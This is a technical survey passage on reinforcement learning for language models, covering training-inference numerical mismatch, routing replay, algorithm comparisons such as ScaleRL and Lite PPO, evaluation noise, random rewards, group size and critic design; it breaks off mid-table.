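IcePop drops badly mismatched tokens instead of capping their weight. The Ling team developed it for a trillion-parameter reasoning model, and INTELLECT-3, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, also uses it. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) describes IcePop as masking tokens based on the ratio between the probabilities the two programs assign them, while keeping PPO's clipping for changes in the policy. Masking treats a large mismatch as an error and discards any useful training signal in those tokens.

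A single threshold may not suit all tokens, though. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the mismatch acts like a shift in a token's log-odds, and that the size of this shift varies much less with the model's confidence than the probability ratio does. A shift of 0.1 changes a probability of 0.01 by about 10% but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1%. The paper therefore caps the shift instead of the ratio, which makes the limit stricter for high-probability tokens. On three mixture-of-experts models, this gave the best average score of the methods tested.

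### More precise arithmetic

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the error itself by replacing BF16 with FP16, an older 16-bit format. BF16 uses 8 bits for the range and 7 for the digits, while FP16 uses 5 for the range and 10 for the digits. FP16 therefore spaces numbers near 1 eight times as finely, and both orders of addition in the earlier example give 1 + 1/128. Over whole responses, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

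In one experiment, GRPO trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in BF16 on the 1,460 mathematics problems that later served as DPPO's stability test. Accuracy peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. TIS raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but only delayed the collapse. With a stricter correction, which computes one ratio per response and discards responses whose ratio exceeds a cap, training was stable but slow, and accuracy reached 95%.

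With FP16, training reached 99%, and even a plain policy gradient with importance ratios and no clipping beat every BF16 method. The differences between the algorithms almost disappeared. This is strong evidence that the BF16 comparison had mostly measured how well each algorithm copes with rounding errors. The success without clipping may not generalize, however, because an unclipped policy gradient collapsed on the same problems in the DPPO experiments.

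Before training, the model scored lower on AIME 2024 with FP16 (20.1%) than with BF16 (22.6%), so FP16 did not help by making the model better at mathematics. Training in BF16 was also stable when the inference engine used 32 bits, but generation then took nearly three times as long. FP16 adds no time, and it makes TIS's additional forward pass unnecessary. However, its range is narrow, so small gradients round to zero unless the software scales up the loss first, and very large models might produce numbers above its maximum of about 66,000.

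The MiniMax-M1 team had noticed the mismatch some months earlier and, according to Ma and colleagues, reduced it by computing the output layer in 32-bit precision. This layer gives every possible next token a score, and the model exponentiates the scores to compute probabilities. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/8, so rounding can shift a score near 20 by up to 1/16, which changes the token's odds by about 6%. With 32 bits this error is negligible, but errors from earlier layers remain. Qi and colleagues cite two groups whose training still collapsed when they changed only the output layer, although ScaleRL later adopted the change.

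### When the two programs choose different experts

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last place, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and the token goes through a different computation. In the test by Ma and colleagues, about 10% of routing decisions differed between SGLang and Megatron, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

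Their remedy, rollout routing replay (R3), records which experts the inference engine used and makes the training software use the same ones. Let $I_i$ be 1 if the engine used expert $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $s_i$ be the training software's own score for that expert. The expert's output then gets the weight

$$g_i = \frac{I_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\, e^{s_j}}.$$

The engine chooses the experts, but their weights still depend on the training software's scores, so gradients can reach the router. Replay halved the KL divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's value. This reduces the typical factor for a 10,000-token response from 4.6 million to about 1,800. Replay increased training time by about 3%.

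The next table gives the best average score, in percent, on four mathematics benchmarks during 180 steps of training. Both columns are for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with one update per batch.

| Method | After supervised fine-tuning | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2, collapsed at step 60 | 61.7, collapsed at step 105 |
| GRPO with TIS | 66.2, collapsed at step 105 | 69.2 |
| GRPO with replay | 71.8 | 70.7 |
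| GRPO with TIS and replay | 70.1 | 69.2 |

These GRPO runs made only one update per batch, so their collapses can't have come from reusing old data. The success of routing replay suggests that routing was the main cause. In a separate experiment on software engineering tasks, GRPO stayed stable with routing replay but collapsed after about 90 steps without it.

Later experience with replay has been mixed. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important stability change specific to mixture-of-experts models. In *Relax* (2026), replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% but did not change the reward curve. A run that isn't close to collapse may gain little from it. *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that replay may do little in asynchronous training, where generation and training run at the same time and the mismatch has many other causes. The recorded choices also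 become outdated as training changes the router, which *PR2* (2026) tries to solve by predicting the router's next changes.

### Which algorithms were treating a software fault?

GSPO's advantage over GRPO seems to have come largely from routing. In further runs by Ma and colleagues, with eight updates per batch, GSPO averaged 66.8% and GRPO 48.8%. When both used replay, GSPO scored 69.0% and GRPO 68.1%, so the gap fell from 18 points to about one. Software accounts for only part of that drop, because replay also corrects for changes in the router between updates. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that importance correction, clipping and replay all stabilize training, and that stable runs from the same base model reach similar performance.

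PPO's clipping is a poor remedy for numerical errors. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on number puzzles under two kinds of artificially severe mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer. The inference engine either rounded its numbers to 8-bit integers or received new weights only every 64 steps. Training with PPO and DAPO collapsed with the rounding but not with the old weights.

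Marek and Ryabinin explain the collapse by what happens when every response gets the same reward. With on-policy data, the average gradient is then zero, by the same proof that justifies a baseline. With tokens from the engine's distribution $\mu$ and gradients from the training software's $\pi_\theta$, the average update at a given position is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[A]\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] + \mathrm{Cov}_\mu(A,\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta).$$

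Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to high rewards. The product before it, called drift, pulls the model toward the engine's distorted copy of the model when the expected advantage is positive and pushes it away when the expected advantage is negative. Subtracting the group mean doesn't remove drift, because some partial responses are more likely than others to lead to high rewards. The error builds up because the engine receives the model's new weights after each step and distorts them again, whereas imitating a fixed teacher would do little harm.

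Their method, score centering, subtracts $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$ from each token's gradient, which removes the drift without an importance ratio. This correction helps mainly when the mismatch is large. With a 30-billion-parameter model and an 8-bit floating-point engine, even uncorrected training stayed stable for 800 steps. When the engine also stored its record of earlier tokens in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering and TIS reached 52% and 51% accuracy on the training problems. With an even less precise engine, score centering reached 30% and TIS 12%.

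Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the corrections on the same kind of puzzles. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps, either with an engine that rounded to 8 bits or with one that kept its initial weights throughout. The model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles before training and 46.5% after on-policy training.

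| Correction | Rounded engine | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO clipping | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| TIS | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| TIS with score centering | 46.0 | 32.0 |

The numerical error stayed about the same size during training, so removing its average effect was enough. The error from old weights grew with every update, and no correction in the table came close to on-policy training. PPO failed with old weights here but survived in Marek and Ryabinin's experiment because the two groups used different probabilities as the baseline for its ratio. Marek and Ryabinin used the engine's probabilities at the time of sampling, whereas Li and colleagues used the training software's probabilities just before each batch, which don't show how far the policy has already moved.

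### Does exact agreement make correction unnecessary?

When training uses fresh data, removing the mismatch between the inference and training software seems to prevent instability. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training software's bit for bit. The researchers trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using REINFORCE with one update per batch. With the inference engine vLLM, the training reward began to fall after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact and everything else unchanged, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534.

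In another experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained using GRPO with four updates per batch kept its reward around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, the reward fell to about 0.4 when the engine supplied $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and to nearly zero when the training software recomputed it. Runs with other random seeds led to the same conclusion. GRPO kept its clipping in all these runs, so exact agreement between the engine and the training software replaced the correction for software errors, but clipping still limited the policy's movement.

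A good correction can work almost as well as exact agreement. Combining TIS with a rule that discards responses with a large total mismatch followed VeXact's results closely. In a similar test by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed without correction but went smoothly with either importance weights or exact agreement. Exact agreement also slows generation. Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic kernels took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short responses, compared with 26 seconds for standard vLLM, though the lab had not put much effort into speed. Exact agreement also doesn't solve the problem of responses generated with old weights, which are hard to avoid when some agent tasks take minutes and others take days.

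The mismatch depended on the learning rate as well as the software. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model whose mismatch rose sharply at about step 300, just as its accuracy collapsed. Of the importance-sampling corrections they tried, only token-level TIS prevented the collapse, and they report that changing the numerical precision did not prevent it. With the same software, cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch low. They suspect that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where small rounding errors have larger effects. A low learning rate also slows early progress, so they start at the normal rate and halve it repeatedly. They base the interval between halvings on when responses suddenly grow longer, which in their runs happened well before the collapse.

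## Which differences survive controlled comparison?

Most of the choices that separate GRPO, DAPO and related algorithms affect how fast a model learns more than how good it eventually becomes. This is the main result of ScaleRL, a comparison that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The changes that seemed to raise the final score most were mainly fixes for instability, and they helped much less when the recipe was already stable. Smaller studies often report a clear winner, but their results conflict, sometimes because of the age of the data, the baseline or a programming error.

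### Ceiling and efficiency

An algorithm that leads after a day of training may level off early, while a slower one overtakes it later. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a way to tell the two apart without running every experiment to the end. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of them, and tested the model on those every 100 steps, with 16 answers per problem. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores:

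$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_C$ is the average score after $C$ GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the score at the start. $A$ is the performance ceiling, the score the recipe approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ describe compute efficiency.

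Two runs of their final recipe show why the distinction matters. With 768 responses per batch, the fitted values were $A = 0.610$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ and $B = 1.92$. With 2,048 responses, they were $A = 0.645$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$ and $B = 1.70$. According to these curves, after 4,000 GPU-hours the small-batch model has made 70% of its eventual gain and the large-batch model only 15%, so anyone who stopped there would choose the small batch. After 100,000 GPU-hours, both have made at least about 98% of their eventual gain, and the large batch is ahead because its ceiling is higher.

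The curve also predicted well. When fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a 100,000-hour run, it gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the score leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave an impossible ceiling of 1.0 on the same data.

### Adding parts and taking them away

Khatri and colleagues tested most choices twice. First they changed one thing at a time in a starting recipe of GRPO with DAPO's uneven clipping limits and no KL penalty, using 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. Then they combined the best options into the ScaleRL recipe and returned one component at a time to its original setting, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run, or more than eight days on 80 accelerators.

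| Choice | Added to the starting recipe | Reversed in the final recipe |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO's loss instead of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling (GSPO did almost as well) | Similar ceiling, lower efficiency |
| 32-bit output layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Similar ceiling |
| Dividing by the batch's standard deviation | About the same as dividing by the group's, or not dividing | Similar ceiling |
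| One average over all tokens of a prompt's responses | Highest ceiling of three rules | Similar ceiling |
| Leaving groups with equal rewards out of the average | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Streaming generation | Similar ceiling, much higher efficiency | Similar ceiling |

With streaming generation, the machines that generate responses receive each new set of weights as soon as it is ready, even in the middle of a response, instead of first finishing a large batch with the old weights.

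Three runs of the full recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most ±0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. None of the reversals moved the ceiling by more than 0.02, including a seventh that replaced forced stops for overlong responses with a length penalty. To compare efficiency, they refitted the curves with a common ceiling, which gave an exponent $B$ of 2.01 for the full recipe and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. Well past the midpoint, the share of the gain still missing is roughly $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$, so doubling the compute divides it by about 4.0 for the full recipe and 3.4 with DAPO's loss.

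The loss and the output layer mattered much more in the first test than in the second, partly because changing either one addresses the same problem. Rounding in the output layer distorts the importance ratios, which can remove tokens' gradients under DAPO's loss but not under CISPO's. More precise arithmetic removes much of the distortion, so a recipe that already includes one of these changes benefits less from the other. Consistent with this, the 32-bit layer helped a lot with losses like GRPO's and DAPO's, but hardly at all with CISPO in the 8-billion-parameter model. It did still help when Khatri and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model.

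The starting recipe also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its responses were hitting the length limit. Since the fits leave out the first 1,500 hours, a ceiling such as 0.52 is estimated from a short stretch of training just before the instability. The margin of 0.02 comes from long, stable runs, so the early estimates are probably less certain than that. A gain of 0.09 is still large, but it may come more from delaying the instability than from raising the limit on what the model can learn.

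Khatri and colleagues don't conclude that the loss is unimportant. Raising DAPO's upper clipping limit raised its ceiling up to a point and then lowered it. CISPO performed about the same with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO worked poorly at the scale of clipping its inventors recommend and well with limits about ten times as wide, but some of its runs diverged halfway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this on the 8-billion-parameter model but not on Scout. So the case for CISPO in this study is mostly that it needs less tuning, and partly that it learns somewhat faster.

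Larger changes to the setup changed the ceiling more than reversing any choice in the final recipe. Increasing the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, and so did using the larger batch. Switching to Scout raised it to 0.710. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

The study has gaps that limit its use for ranking algorithms. Its recipe fixes the learning rate at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, although Engstrom and colleagues had shown with PPO that the best learning rate can depend on the clipping. Nearly all the runs were on mathematics, and none of the tests included a critic.

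### A recipe with two techniques

*Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) used much less compute and also cast doubt on the need for more elaborate algorithms. Its method, Lite PPO, keeps PPO's clipped loss without a critic and adds only two techniques: it subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation, and it averages the loss over all tokens at once. On the base versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Lite PPO beat both GRPO and DAPO in average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

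The choice of base models matters here, because several of DAPO's other techniques worked only in particular settings:

- Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 helped post-trained models, whose entropy would otherwise have collapsed. It did little for base models and sometimes hurt them. Only about 0.3% of the base models' updates hit the limit in the first place.
- The best limit also depended on size. The post-trained 4-billion-parameter model kept improving up to 0.32, the highest value tested, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 0.28.
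- Leaving overlong responses out of the loss helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens and did little when it was 20,000. With the longer limit, the responses that ran over were more often endless repetition than unfinished reasoning.

In the base-model comparison, DAPO therefore included techniques that did little for base models. The result is a good argument against adding techniques by default, but it doesn't establish that Lite PPO would outperform DAPO on a post-trained model, where the same study found that averaging within each response usually worked better.

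ScaleRL uses close variants of both Lite PPO techniques. Reverting either to GRPO's version left ScaleRL's performance ceiling within the margin of error, so Lite PPO's advantage may be mainly in speed or stability. However, the two studies used different models and budgets, and Liu, Liu and colleagues did not fit curves that could distinguish faster early improvement from a higher ceiling.

### When the label hides the cause

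A comparison in a single setting can mislead even when the measured gap is real. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO or REINFORCE++ to train agents on a text-based crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated grid world (BabyAI) and web search. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and algorithm | TextCraft | BabyAI | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 75.0 | 93.3 | 25.8 |
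| Qwen2.5-3B, REINFORCE++ | 28.0 | 70.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 83.0 | 92.2 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE++ | 73.0 | 84.4 | 24.0 |

The smaller model trained with GRPO beat the larger one trained with REINFORCE++ on all three tasks. Xi and colleagues infer that GRPO has a fundamental advantage and attribute it to its "learned baseline". But GRPO's baseline is the average reward of the group, which is calculated rather than learned.

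A more likely explanation is that GRPO compares attempts at the same task, whereas the single-response version of REINFORCE++ compares each attempt with the average of the whole batch. Xi and colleagues seem to have used the single-response version, since they don't mention a group in their description of REINFORCE++. Before training, their 3-billion-parameter model solved 35% of the shallowest TextCraft tasks, 7% of those one level deeper and none of the rest, so advantages measured against a batch average depend heavily on task difficulty. If this is the cause, the group version of REINFORCE++ should close most of the gap. That version slightly outscored GRPO in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

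The gap is also much smaller for the larger model. TextCraft has 100 test tasks, so a 10-point difference there is less than two standard errors. The paper's main results also list a TextCraft score of 89, instead of 83, for what appears to be the same GRPO-trained 7-billion-parameter agent.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, instead found that RLOO clearly beat GRPO over three runs of each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching and reading the live web. The age of the data can explain the gap, because RLOO's rollouts always came from the current model, while GRPO's came from a copy refreshed only every eight updates. The baseline can't explain it, since the two algorithms' advantages differ only in scale.

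They recognized this and tested Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's normalization, while keeping the old data. It did no better than GRPO, so they attribute RLOO's lead to fresh data. That seems right, and it means GRPO might have matched RLOO if it had also used fresh data. But this doesn't mean old data always hurts, since Khatri and colleagues found that streaming generation worked equally well whether training ran up to four or up to eight steps ahead.

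Changing the reward can matter far more than changing the algorithm. Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, trained Qwen3-8B on tasks that need up to six tool calls, each using the results of earlier ones. With a reward for correct answers in a valid format, the model reached 66% accuracy. When it also earned partial credit for valid tool names, correct parameters and calls that ran without errors, it reached 99%. With this expanded reward, GRPO, DAPO and a version of GRPO with batch-wide normalization performed about equally.

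Reward differences within groups explain much of this. Before training, the model solved none of the tasks that needed two or more calls. With a simple reward, nearly every group of eight attempts at such a task failed in the same way, so every advantage in those groups was zero and no choice of loss could help. Partial credit gave attempts within a group different rewards. The tie between the algorithms is less informative than it looks, because Kulkarni and colleagues describe a setup with one update per batch, where DAPO's clipping limits have no effect.

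### One codebase is not enough

Running every algorithm in the same software removes one source of confusion and can introduce another. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 post-training algorithms in one framework and trained about 240 models, all from the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. These are the accuracies on GSM8K for the three methods that sample fresh responses:

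| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.56 | 31.16 |
| SGRPO (a GRPO variant) | 32.45 | 58.00 |
| GSPO | 19.86 | 39.58 |
| CISPO | 0.15 | 5.23 |

A score of 0.15% is two correct answers out of 1,319, while the untrained model got about 258. Li marks both CISPO results as pathological, and they almost certainly reflect an implementation error. On fresh data, CISPO's first update differs from GRPO's only in weighting, so a correct version should not destroy a model that GRPO improves. Li also describes CISPO as a sentence-level method with per-token clipping, which is not how MiniMax's algorithm works. These results are therefore not evidence against the algorithm that MiniMax and ScaleRL used successfully. GSPO's near-zero gain at the smaller size may also be unreliable.

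Li's main finding is that rankings reverse with model size. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, came last of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. But Li did not train any GRPO variant above 1.5 billion, so the finding covers only supervised and preference-based methods.

Much of the difference on GSM8K also comes from formatting. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when the grader required a particular answer format and 62.9% when it accepted others. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on the harder MATH benchmark. An algorithm that quickly teaches a model the expected answer format can therefore appear to improve the model's mathematical ability.

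The most careful part of the study compares DPO with 19 variants, using five random seeds for each method, for a total of 100 runs. None of the variants was significantly better than plain DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. The best variant scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, which would have looked convincing in a paper about that variant alone.

### How large is the noise?

A study can easily underestimate random variation, as Li found by accident. The training-data shuffler ignored the random seed, so supposedly independent runs of the offline methods were identical and showed no variation. After the bug was fixed, the standard deviation between runs reached 2.0 points.

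Suppose two algorithms each have a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs. With one run of each, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so even a gap of 5 points could be chance. Detecting a true difference of 2 points at two standard errors takes eight runs of each. Almost no one does this because, at the scale of ScaleRL's removal tests, those 16 runs would take 256,000 GPU-hours.

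Larger models don't necessarily give less noisy results. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model differed only in their seed, but the spread in their scores was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. The runs used supervised fine-tuning on a small budget, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

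Evaluation adds noise even when the trained model stays the same. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), by Hochlehnert and colleagues, tested nine models with 20 seeds each. With a single attempt per problem, accuracy varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds more than 3 points. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but independent answers to 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure is more likely a range.

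Averaging 16 or 32 attempts per problem removes most of this evaluation noise, and many of the better studies do so. But it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, so a paper can report a very precise score for one model when training with another seed could have produced a model with a different score.

### Learning from random rewards

The choice of base model can distort a comparison even more than noise can. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), rewards assigned by coin toss raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. In theory, the model should learn nothing from such random rewards, because their expected gradient is zero, by the same proof that justifies a baseline. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer. *Checking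 the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable graders, lists three competing explanations for the result.

Clipping is one explanation for why training on random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average as long as a token's probability ratio stays within the clipping limits. Once the ratio rises above the upper limit, PPO drops the positive updates and keeps the negative ones, so the average update pushes the token's probability back down. If the ratio falls below the lower limit, the average update pushes the probability back up. But a token that is already very likely can't reach the upper limit, because its probability can't exceed 1, so clipping can only push it up. Over time, this favors what the model already tended to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which works well for it on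 math problems.

The second is contamination, meaning the model saw the test problems in pretraining. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

A third explanation for the gains from random rewards is the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and it also finds gains in models outside the Qwen family. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the policy. A more concentrated policy can score higher if its most likely answers were already good.

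A later experiment favors an explanation based on the model and the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a partly pretrained OLMo 2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Even a nonsensical problem can lead a model to produce mathematical reasoning, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

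The explanations are compatible, and the experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each contributes. Whichever matters more, if random rewards produce almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones, most of an algorithm's gain on that model and benchmark is weak evidence of how well it uses its reward. Several of the comparisons in earlier sections used Qwen2.5-Math. Base models also respond differently to genuine rewards. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) cites work by Gandhi and colleagues in which reinforcement learning helped Qwen a great deal and Llama only marginally.

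### How many rollouts per prompt?

The size of the group is a setting that most comparisons fix once and then ignore, although the best value changes with the budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on this question with two Qwen models and a Llama model. They write the total number of rollouts as

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of prompts per batch, $n$ the number of rollouts per prompt and $M$ the number of updates. With 32 prompts per batch, a budget of about a million rollouts pays for 4,096 updates with groups of 8, or 64 updates with groups of 512.

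Runs with small groups improved faster at first and then leveled off. The best group size grew with the budget up to a limit. On problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, that limit was 512, and groups of 2,048 brought no further benefit. A comparison run on a small budget would therefore favor smaller groups than one run on a large budget.

On hard problems, which the model initially solved at most 6% of the time, the best group size stopped growing earlier. This is surprising because a small group rarely contains a success. Cheng and colleagues explain that very large groups use much of the budget on problems the model still can't solve, while smaller groups allow more updates on problems where it is making progress.

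On easy problems, larger groups mostly raised the share of problems that the model solved on all four attempts. On hard problems, they mostly raised the share that it solved at least once. The best group size therefore depends on whether a developer wants consistent answers or occasional solutions to hard problems.

On easy problems, varying the number of prompts per batch changed the validation reward by only 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of rollouts per prompt. On hard problems the two effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%. A small training set also limited how many rollouts per prompt were useful. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best number peaked at 256, and using more led to overfitting.

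ScaleRL found that changing the group size from 8 to 32 at a fixed total batch hardly affected its curves, and the fitted ceilings ran from 0.585 to 0.610 in no consistent order. This seems to contradict the results above, but 8 to 32 is a narrow range compared with 8 to 2,048, and with a batch of 768 responses, every increase in group size meant fewer prompts. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups helped at high budgets with PPO and CISPO as well as GRPO, so the benefit does not seem to depend on which of these losses a developer chooses.

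## When is a critic worth its cost?

A critic is worth using mainly when rollouts are long and compute-intensive and each update uses few of them. With large batches, GRPO usually performs as well with less compute. Early critics failed at long reasoning largely because developers kept settings from robotics and short-response RLHF that don't suit responses of thousands of tokens. Several groups have since fixed these problems, and the developers of GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, used a critic to train it on agent tasks in 2026.

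### A critic that couldn't compare steps

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested whether PPO's critic could tell good steps of a solution from bad ones. They trained DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, on MATH problems. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they had the model finish it 256 times and counted how often the answer was right.

Even late in training, only about 65% of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did so barely more often than chance. Its errors grew toward the end of a solution. They suspect that the critic had memorized typical openings and could not generalize to the more varied later steps.

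By the usual measure, this critic looked well trained. Explained variance is the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant guess and negative for anything worse. PPO's critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, but a critic can score that high just by recognizing hard problems. Suppose the model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 or 0.05 from the prompt alone has an explained variance of 0.81, even though it gives every step of a solution the same value. Such a critic adds little to what GRPO gets from the group's mean reward.

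VinePPO replaces the critic with more sampling. The model writes nine new continuations from the start of each reasoning step, and their average reward is the value estimate. A step's advantage is the change in value from its start to its end, and the rest of the algorithm is PPO. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and GSM8K. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time because it needed far fewer updates.

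Accurate credit for single steps is therefore useful, at least on these problems, but estimating it by sampling takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution needs 90 continuations, which together contain about 50 times as much text as the solution. That may be acceptable for short answers, but not for an agent that needs several minutes per attempt. A good critic would provide the same information in a single pass.

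### Why PPO collapsed on long responses

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause of the bad predictions. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with the usual PPO settings, its responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They blame two practices carried over from RLHF.

One problem is starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model tends to give unfinished text low scores, as in the summarization example from Huang and colleagues. A critic that starts this way predicts a higher value after almost every token, whatever the token is, and GAE adds these rises into the advantages. Early tokens have the most rises ahead of them, so they get the largest advantages, and the policy drifts toward short responses. Yuan and colleagues therefore pretrain the critic. They generate responses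 with a frozen policy and train only the critic on the final rewards until its error is low.

The other habit is using $\lambda = 0.95$ to compute the critic's training target. Thousands of tokens before the end, the final reward has almost no weight in that target, so the critic mostly learns to reproduce its own earlier predictions. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ for the critic, which makes the target simply the final reward, and keep a value below 1 for the policy. They call the result value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it gave these accuracies on AIME, in percent:

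| Method | AIME |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic, one $\lambda$ for both networks | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. On science questions and programming, the two were practically tied.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that a policy can use any value function for GAE without additional bias, but their proof covers only the prediction that GAE subtracts as a baseline. When $\lambda$ is below 1, GAE also uses later predictions in place of the final reward, and errors in those predictions bias the gradient, as in the collapse they traced to the reward model.

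The right $\lambda$ for the policy is less clear. In VC-PPO, accuracy was 41.3% at $\lambda = 0.95$, 41.9% at 0.99 and only 29.4% at 1. But *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used plain PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe on the same 32-billion-parameter base model with a tenth of the training steps. The two projects used different data and settings, so their results needn't conflict. A poor critic can't bias the gradient at $\lambda = 1$, so that setting is safer until the critic is accurate enough to justify a lower value.

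*VAPO* (2025), which also builds on VC-PPO, makes $\lambda$ depend on the length $L$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The table shows how much weight the final reward has in the first token's advantage under a fixed $\lambda$ and under this rule.

| Response length | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0.999$ | Adaptive, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
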